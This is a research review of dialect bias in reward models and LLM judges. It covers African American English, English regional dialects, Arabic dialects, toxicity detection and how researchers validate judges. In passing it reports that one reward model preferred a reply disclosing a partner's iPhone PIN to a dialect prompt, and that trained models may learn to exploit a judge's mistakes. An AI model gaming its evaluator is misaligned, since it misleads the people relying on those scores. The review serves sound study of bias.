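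| Score both versions of a reply to a dialect prompt | Translated | All 17 favoured the standard reply (0.34 to 0.85) |
| Score both versions of a reply to a standard prompt | Translated | All 17 favoured the standard reply (0.39 to 0.96) |

The first result, an average fall in accuracy of about four points, suggests that the models were worse at telling good dialect answers from bad ones. It does not show a preference for the standard, because both answers were in the dialect, and a model that took the same amount off every dialect answer would have been just as accurate as before. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

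Mire and colleagues assumed that people would still prefer the same answers after translation and checked this only on a small scale. They also did not compare the translations with standard text containing the same number of odd spellings, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from the spelling rather than the dialect's grammar.

### Why the two sets of text gave different results

Every model favoured the standard on translated answers, often strongly, but more models favoured the dialect on human-written text. The most obvious explanation is that the translations are not very good. One asks the user to "uploat" blood test results, which a reward model could mark down simply as a misspelling.

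A dialect classifier provides some support for this explanation. It estimated a 6 percent chance that the better answers in RewardBench were in African American English, and translation raised that figure only to 10 percent. The figure for the human-written dialect texts was 39 percent. The reward models thus most consistently penalized the text that the classifier scored as less dialectal. But the classifier was trained on tweets, so it may miss dialect in a long chatbot answer.

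The direction of translation may also matter. In RewardBench, the standard version is the original and the dialect version is a rewrite, while the tweets were written in dialect and rewritten in the standard. A reward model that favoured original text would therefore favour the standard in RewardBench and the dialect in the tweets. Nine of the 17 models showed this pattern, although this does not prove that they favoured original text.

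The empty prompts are another problem, because reward models normally score a response to a prompt. The three models that favoured human-written dialect most strongly were all DPO models, so how the researchers calculated these models' rewards may have affected the result.

Another possible explanation is that reward models penalize dialect in an assistant's reply but not in a tweet, because the preference data they learned from contain almost no assistant replies in dialect. That would make the translated results more relevant to chatbots, not less. Mire and colleagues found very little African American English in the public datasets used to train these models. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would need fluent speakers to write good and bad chatbot answers in both varieties, as Mire and colleagues recommend.

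A dialect prompt made little difference to which reply the models scored higher. In 13 of the 17 models, it slightly reduced the standard reply's advantage, but the largest reduction was from 0.96 to 0.85. Training a chatbot on these scores would push it towards standard English even when the user writes in dialect. The replies were again machine translations, so lower scores for clumsy text would produce the same result. A push towards standard English may suit some users, since the students in Finch and colleagues' study rated a standard English text chatbot highest, but it would not suit those who want a reply in dialect.

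### When only the question is in dialect

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models and got less consistent results. Yang used 1,200 reasoning problems, each in a standard version and an African American English version, and paired both versions with the same correct answer. Reward models that responded only to meaning would give the two versions the same reward on average.

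Of the ten models, five gave significantly higher rewards when the question was in standard English, three gave significantly higher rewards when it was in dialect, and two showed no significant difference. The direction also changed with the task. Averaged across all ten models, programming problems got a higher reward in standard English (by 0.43), while logic and planning problems got a higher reward in dialect (by 0.08 and 0.14). Mathematics showed no significant difference. All the effects were small, at no more than 0.25 on the scale in the table above.

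Even closely related reward models had opposite biases. The research institute Ai2 built two reward models from different versions of the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The one built from the base version favoured standard questions by 0.41, while the one built from the version trained to follow instructions favoured dialect questions by 0.19.

Yang also scored answers to a prompt for the greatest thing ever in one word or subword (part of a word). Each answer occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", or only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". On average, the reward models gave the dialect items higher scores, although the raw scores for Indian English showed no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that reward models lower the score for each dialect word. It is weak evidence that they score words higher for being dialect,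 because the two lists differ in other ways too, and an item like "Calculate" is a strange answer to the prompt in any variety.

Together these results rule out a uniform penalty on any text that contains African American English. They do not contradict Mire and colleagues' finding that all 17 models favoured standard answers in the translated set, because that test changed the answer, while Yang's changed only the question.

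Training depends only on the gaps between rewards for answers to the same question, so taking 0.43 off the reward for every answer to a dialect question would not affect training. Dialect in a question does harm if it changes which answer gets the highest reward, as it may have done with the iPhone PIN. Yang's comparison of average rewards does not measure whether this happens.

Current evidence shows that many reward models score standard English chatbot answers higher than machine-made African American English versions, and that many are somewhat worse at ranking answers in those versions. How they would score answers by fluent writers of the dialect is still unknown, so it is safer not to conclude that they are biased against African American English in general.

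Both studies tested reward models only in English. *Cheems* (2025) tests them in Chinese, using human judgments, but does not compare varieties of Chinese. A reward model could do well on such a test and still be poor at scoring answers in Cantonese or a regional dialect of Mandarin.

### Bias in finished chatbots

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Eve Fleisig and colleagues studied how ChatGPT responds to different varieties of English, including which dialect features its replies lose and how speakers rate those replies. Mire and colleagues cite the study as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 perform worse for some dialects. They also cite *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), in which Michael Ryan and colleagues found that preference training affected several varieties of English unequally.

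The two studies support different claims. Poor replies from a finished chatbot could come from any stage of its development. Evidence about the effects of preference training helps more in tracing the cause, but it does not show whether the problem was the raters, the answers they compared or the training method.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also do worse with dialect. Yang gave the reasoning problems to eight models, including GPT-5.5. All eight solved fewer problems in African American English, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1 percent of the standard problems and 88.0 percent of the dialect ones.

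These problems test understanding, not which variety a model writes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* studies models that change the dialect into standard English without indicating it. The researchers had tweets translated into standard English and back, and asked annotators separately whether the standard version kept the meaning and whether the original sounded natural. They also asked the annotators which region's African American English they knew best. Asking about meaning and naturalness separately is a good way to study lost features, because a reply can keep a message's meaning and lose all of its dialect.

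Some of the disadvantage exists before any rater is involved. Yang measured how well nine base models predicted the standard and dialect versions of each problem, and all nine predicted the dialect version less accurately. On average, a token in the standard version was about 1.75 times as probable as one in the dialect version. Reward models usually start from language models like these, so they may inherit some of this difficulty with dialect.

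Preference training can then amplify small differences, as the formula for the optimum predicts. *PRISM-X* (2026) provides evidence of this for other traits. Models with preference training wrote first replies that were 71 characters longer on average and scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. People also tended to prefer longer replies.

There is therefore fairly strong evidence that finished models work less well for speakers of African American English, but much weaker evidence that preference ratings are the reason.

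### Studies that change the raters

Mire et al. and Yang tested existing reward models and did not compare models trained on different people's ratings. Raters who don't know a dialect probably cause some of the bias, since such raters mislabel dialect tweets. But a reward model could also favour the standard variety because the dialect answers in its training data were rare or contained more mistakes, or because its base model was trained on little dialect text.

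At least two studies vary who does the rating, though neither measures dialect. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. They then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and repeated this with seven starting models.

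Models trained on white raters' judgments of emotional awareness scored about five percentage points higher on that quality than models trained on Black raters' judgments, but did not differ significantly from them in toxicity. This shows that changing the raters can change the finished model, but not that white raters were better judges. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white participants had, and the final scores came from another language model, GPT-4o mini, whose scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to the white raters'. The comparison is also imperfect because each person rated only five of the 1,761 answers, so the two groups probably did not rate exactly the same ones.

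How the researchers combined the ratings also mattered. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on majority votes. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed worked worst, probably because raters disagreed about 85 percent of the answers, so little data would have remained. A developer who discards disagreements about dialect might likewise lose most of what speakers could contribute.

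Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, selected a panel of raters much as organizers of a citizens' assembly do. They chose 145 people from a pool of 1,394 from the PRISM dataset so that the panel roughly matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, employment and marital status. They trained one model on the panel's 5,737 comparisons and another on all 57,750, with the same number of training steps.

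The language model GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers against 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. It ranked the panel's model above the other in 61.8 percent of comparisons. Keeping all the raters but giving more weight to those likely to be chosen for a panel had a much smaller effect (52.0 percent).

Training on a tenth of the data, from carefully chosen people, therefore worked better than training on all of it. But Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel, so part of the advantage may come from those particular 145 people. Only 56 of them were in the study's US group, even though the panel matched US figures. Language variety was not among the seven characteristics.

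A direct test for dialect would keep the prompts, answers and training method the same and change only who rates. Fluent speakers would first write a dialect version of each standard answer with the same content. One panel of speakers and one of outsiders would then compare the same pairs, and researchers would train several copies of a reward model on each panel's choices. The results could point to different causes:

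| Panels' choices | Reward models' scores | Most likely cause of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Only outsiders favour the standard | Only the outsiders' models favour it | Who rated |
| Both panels favour the standard | Both sets of models favour it | A preference that speakers share |
| Neither panel favours the standard | Both sets of models favour it anyway | The starting model or the training method |

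Detecting a large difference between the panels would take few ratings. If outsiders chose the standard 70 percent of the time and speakers 40 percent, about 40 independent ratings from each panel would detect the difference four times out of five. If speakers chose it 65 percent of the time, each panel would need about 1,400. Training reward models would take many more than 40 ratings, and finding enough speakers would be the hard part.

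Language models may not be reliable substitutes for different kinds of human raters, though they would cost less. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) told language models to rate text as members of 11 demographic groups. On politeness, these instructions brought the models' ratings closer to people's overall, but the ratings moved in the direction that the group actually differed from the average person for only 5 of the 11 groups. An experiment that simulates both speakers and outsiders could therefore miss a real difference between them or find one that doesn't exist.

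## Language models as judges of non-standard varieties

A developer who can find only three speakers of a dialect cannot ask them to read 50,000 answers, but an LLM judge can score that many cheaply. The judge will return a score for any variety, whether or not it can assess it accurately.

Older automatic measures work poorly for dialects. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, point out that when an Arabic dialect has no fixed spelling, many good translations can look quite unlike the reference. In their tests, COMET, a measure based on a trained neural network, mostly gave higher scores to Modern Standard Arabic than to dialect. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a new Arabic language model, gives similar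 reasons for scoring dialect translations with LLM judges instead of BLEU.

An LLM judge can do better if its instructions mention the dialect. Jon and colleagues told GPT-5 nano to deduct up to 50 points out of 100 for the wrong dialect. When it judged translations into Egyptian Arabic, the average score it gave each system correlated well with human ratings. The instruction was needed because a translation can be accurate but in the wrong dialect. Human raters gave one system 93 out of 100 for accuracy but only 36.4 for dialect. But the comparison covered just 100 sentences and four systems, and telling Egyptian Arabic from Standard Arabic is much easier than judging whether a sentence is good Egyptian Arabic.

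### Why the method is circular

A language model learns mainly from text in standard varieties, and then from raters who mostly compare standard answers. If a developer uses that model to judge dialect answers and trains another model on its verdicts, the second model will write more of whatever the judge rated highly. A later judge may then learn from the second model's output. Unless dialect speakers check the verdicts at some point, collecting more verdicts adds no new information about the dialect.

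A language model may be somewhat useful as a judge of dialect, since its training text probably included some, and recognizing a good sentence can be easier than writing one. But its mistakes in writing and in judging are likely to have the same cause. For example, a model trained on little real Cornish English may write poor imitations of it and also rate poor imitations as good.

Tests on whole languages show a similar bias. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1, choose between right and wrong answers to exam questions in 15 languages. The judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. When one answer was in English and the other was not, most models leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was correct. Unfamiliar wording explained only part of this. When an English answer and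 a Chinese answer were equally predictable to one of the judges, it still favoured the English one.

Comparing texts side by side can make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three models 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English. The models rated each tweet for 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness. They rated the African American English tweets less favourably even when given one tweet at a time, and the gap usually grew when they were given both. For DeepSeek-V3, effect sizes rose by an average of 52 percent.

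Naming the dialect widened the side-by-side gap further for two of the three models. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, human workers called fewer tweets offensive once they knew the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues also trained one model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, but this reduced the bias for only some traits and was less reliable in side-by-side comparisons. Rating a tweet for intelligence differs from choosing the better chatbot answer, but preference data also come from side-by-side comparisons, so a developer who tests a judge on one answer at a time may underestimate its bias.

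### A test on four English dialects and West Frisian

Li and de Wynter (2026), in *The Hrunting of AI*, compared LLM judges with native speakers of African American English, Yorkshire English, Cornish English and Geordie, the dialect of Tyneside in north-east England. They added West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands closely related to English, as a control.

They took 1,000 prompts in standard American English, covering chat, school mathematics, programming, cooking and general tasks. A language model adapted the prompts to each variety, and people corrected the results. Four models then answered them, with instructions to write in the variety. Three native speakers of each variety, hired through an outside company, checked the answers against six requirements:

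- The answer is in the variety.
- It suits the culture, makes sense and includes an explanation where one is needed.
- It is correct, including any computer code.
- It is "grammatically correct: coherent, good spelling, etc."
- It is not cut off.
- It follows the prompt completely.

The speakers voted on each of the six requirements, and an answer counted as good only if it passed every vote. Five language models then judged answers using the same rubric. In the table, accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that matched the speakers' combined verdict. The last column shows the judge Qwen3 8B before and after training on speakers' verdicts.

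| Variety | Speakers' agreement (AC1) | Answers rated good, by model | Judges' average accuracy | Qwen3 8B, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.98 | 80–96% | 83.7% | 87.2% → 91.6% |
| Yorkshire | 0.96 | 94–98% | 79.6% | 84.2% → 96.0% |
| Geordie | 0.67 | 53–71% | 59.7% | 64.0% → 62.6% |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 7–39% | 76.6% | 71.9% → 76.8% |
| Cornish | 0.51 | 19–58% | 55.5% | 55.2% → 70.0% |

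Among the English dialects, the judges did much better where speakers agreed more. West Frisian does not fit this pattern. Its speakers agreed less than the Geordie speakers did, but the judges were far more accurate on West Frisian than on Geordie.

The high scores for African American English and Yorkshire are less impressive than they look because speakers approved nearly all the answers in these dialects. A judge that approved everything would have done about as well as the best model. After training, Qwen's results on the 203 test answers match those of such a judge, to within rounding, on all three measures that Li and de Wynter report. Qwen could have caught only a handful of bad answers, so the results don't show that a model can tell good African American English from bad. AC1 also tends to be high when raters approve almost everything, which may explain part of the pattern.

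Before training, the judges were close to useless for Cornish English. GPT-5 mini agreed with the speakers 54.2 percent of the time and approved almost none of the good answers. Training Qwen on speakers' verdicts raised its accuracy by 14.8 points, but it apparently learned more about bad programming answers than about Cornish English grammar. Much of the gain came from programming questions, where accuracy rose by 34.7 points. When Li and de Wynter trained a separate judge for each requirement, accuracy rose by 7.8 points on whether an answer was in Cornish English, but by only 1.9 points on whether it was grammatical.

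DPO failed on the same Cornish data. The resulting judge was right 52.7 percent of the time, 17.3 points below the one that learned directly from speakers' verdicts and 2.5 points below the untrained model. Li and de Wynter suggest that DPO is poor at teaching a model things it does not already know. They tested it on only one dialect and one model, so the result is a reason for caution but may not hold for others.

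Replacing speakers' verdicts with a model's also went badly for Cornish. For each of three varieties, the researchers had the best-performing model write and label 1,000 new examples, then trained Qwen on them. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points for Cornish but rose by 7.5 for Yorkshire and 3.6 for West Frisian. Speakers' verdicts worked better for all three. The artificial labels did the most harm in the variety that the models were worst at judging, as one would expect if the method is circular.

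### Why the Cornish raters disagreed

The Cornish raters' low agreement has at least three possible causes, one of which is that the material may have been hard to judge. Many answers contained computer code, and some were written in the Cornish language, a Celtic language related to Welsh and Breton, instead of English. Speakers complained about this 212 times.

The raters may also have known different dialects, because the prompts asked for "West Country (Cornish) English" and the West Country includes Devon, Somerset and Bristol as well as Cornwall. Native speakers from Bristol and Penzance could give different answers about the same verb. Speech may vary even within Cornwall, and without an agreed spelling, raters have to decide for themselves whether a word is misspelled.

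Li and de Wynter favour an explanation based on numbers of speakers. They argue that a small dialect has few available raters, less agreement about what it consists of, and less text in models' training data. This is plausible, but a study of four dialects with three raters each cannot separate these causes. The population estimates are also rough. The lower figure for Cornish English, 99,754, is the number of people who gave their national identity as Cornish in the 2021 census, which did not ask about dialect.

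The developer could tell the explanations apart with a little more work. Giving raters some answers twice would show whether they found the material hard. If raters are each consistent but disagree with one another, the developer could ask where they grew up and have more people from each place judge the same sentences.

Disagreement among the raters explains only a little of the judges' poor performance. If half the answers are good and raters make mistakes independently, an AC1 of 0.51 means that each rater is right about 86 percent of the time, and a majority of three about 94 percent. A perfect judge would therefore match the majority on about 94 percent of answers, while the real judges matched it on 55.5 percent. This calculation is rough, because the raters may share biases or speak different dialects.

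The requirement that answers be "grammatically correct" is a problem because a rater may take it to mean school grammar. That rater will reject "She be working late" as ungrammatical, and may reject "She is working late" because it isn't African American English. The speakers of African American English approved most answers, so they evidently didn't read the requirement this way, but a language model given the same wording might. The judges did worst on the grammar and variety requirements, with average F1 scores (a measure that combines missed and mistaken approvals) of 75.3 and 77.5, compared with 94.8 for not being cut off.

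A better rubric would have the judge check whether the grammar is possible for speakers of the variety, and accept any spelling they might use. It can also explicitly penalize use of the standard variety. The rubric for *Jais 3* caps the dialect score at 2 for a translation that is mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, however fluent it is. Such a rule stops a judge from rewarding the standard, but it doesn't help the judge recognize a bad imitation of the dialect.

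### Toxicity in 60 varieties

A judge can score every version of a sentence nearly the same and still be wrong. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) started with 380 English sentences that people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. They used translation software and programs that apply dialect rules to produce versions in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups, including 24 varieties of Finnish and 11 of English. Five models then rated every version.

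GPT-4.1 was the most stable model, as its ratings for the dialect and standard versions typically differed by only about 0.4 points. But its ratings differed from human ratings by about 1.7 points, the largest gap of the five models. The first version of the study, from 2024, tested three smaller models with different measures and also found that they did worst on agreement with people. A developer who checks only whether a judge treats dialect and standard alike could therefore choose one that rates both inaccurately.

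Translating sentences out of English changed the ratings more. Sentences that the models had rated as toxic in English scored about 50 percent lower on average after translation, and lower still in Sotho and Kurdish. Qwen2.5 7B also rated up to 59 percent of harmless sentences as toxic in Sotho, while GPT-4.1 usually did so for fewer than 10 percent in any variety. A single model used as a filter could therefore both miss abuse in a small language and delete harmless posts.

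Poor translation may explain some of this, because almost all the text was artificial and the human ratings were for the English originals. Faisal and colleagues checked this for Bengali by having two bilingual people rate 100 translated sentences and their originals. Neither person saw both versions of a sentence. The average ratings were 2.46 and 2.51, so translation had hardly changed the toxicity. Faisal and colleagues did not repeat this check for Sotho or Kurdish, where the models' scores changed most.

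### How often researchers check their judges

Many researchers use LLM judges in languages where nobody has tested them. For *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Doğruöz and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology research, as it stood in November 2025. They found 650 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned language models and judging. Only 49 of these also mentioned several languages or low-resource languages, and 33 of those 49 used a language model to evaluate text.

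Of the 33 papers, 19 covered at least one low-resource language, but only eight drew half or more of their languages from this group. Twenty-three papers compared the judge with people or with known correct answers in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did not check it at all. Three of those eight used the judge on text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Ten of the 33 papers relied only on GPT models.

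Even when researchers check a model's judgments against people's, they may not do so in every language the model judges. Researchers on one project built a judge of conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where Doğruöz and colleagues note that a check is least needed. When researchers did test other languages, the results were often poor. In one study of Indian languages, average agreement between people and GPT-4 (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.49 for choosing between two answers and 0.31 for scoring single answers. Agreement on single answers was especially low in Bengali and Odia.

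The search did not include the word "dialect", so the survey cannot show how often researchers check judges of non-standard varieties. But its recommendations apply to them as well:

- Test the judge in every language where it will be used.
- Have people evaluate at least a small part of the output, and record who they are and how well they know the language.
- Use older measures alongside the judge, because comparing an output with a reference can reveal text in the wrong variety.
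- Test cultural knowledge separately from knowledge of the language.

The second recommendation matters most for dialects. "Agrees with human raters" means little if the humans spoke only the standard.

### When an LLM judge is defensible

Using an LLM as a judge is defensible when speakers have labelled a sample of the same kind of text in the same variety, and the LLM's verdicts match theirs closely enough for the purpose. Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) designed such a check for Egyptian, Moroccan, Levantine and Gulf Arabic in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*. Two annotators for each dialect scored a total of 7,200 outputs without knowing which model had written them. They used the same four scales as the LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, including separate scales for authentic dialect and for formality typical of the standard. A small project could use the same design with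 far fewer outputs.

The sample needs plenty of bad answers, and the developer should report how many of those the judge catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speakers label 100 good and 100 bad answers, and the judge approves 90 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones. It then approves 70 percent of a much larger set. If g is the share that is really good:

0.9g + 0.5(1 − g) = 0.7, so g = 0.5

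After correction, only half the answers are good, although the judge approved 70 percent. This estimate is uncertain because the judge's 50 percent error rate on bad answers comes from a sample of 100. The margin of error on that rate is about 10 points, which alone would allow the share of good answers to be anywhere from about a third to 60 percent. The correction also applies only to the average. It does not show which approvals were wrong, so it can't fix the individual verdicts that a developer would use for training.

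The check also has to cover the models that the judge will score. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a judge's scores for four Arabic dialects were mostly within a point of human scores on average, but the gap was larger for the weakest translation model. A model trained on a judge's scores may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which may be why AI judges' ratings in the MENLO project showed far more improvement than human ratings did. Developers therefore need new labels from speakers after such training. A newer judge also needs a new check. Li and de Wynter tested models from 2025, and later ones may judge Cornish better, but confirming this would require labels from Cornish speakers.

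Developers can detect some faults in a judge without help from speakers. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test in which the judge chooses between a good answer and a copy damaged in a known way, shown in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer fails this test in any language. But the developer needs a good answer and has to know how to damage it. Linguists have already learned from speakers which changes break the rule for habitual "be", whereas for an under-documented dialect the developer would need speakers to write the pairs.

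Until speakers have checked a model's judgments, it is safer to use the model for narrow tasks such as finding answers that are cut off, code that does not run, or text in an entirely different language. A model cannot establish whether people in a particular village use a construction that nobody has written down, and using several models will not help if they were all trained on much the same text. It also cannot determine whether speakers want a chatbot to use their dialect. Oh and colleagues gave their LLM judges human annotations to work from, and still treated the scores as only a rough way to compare models.
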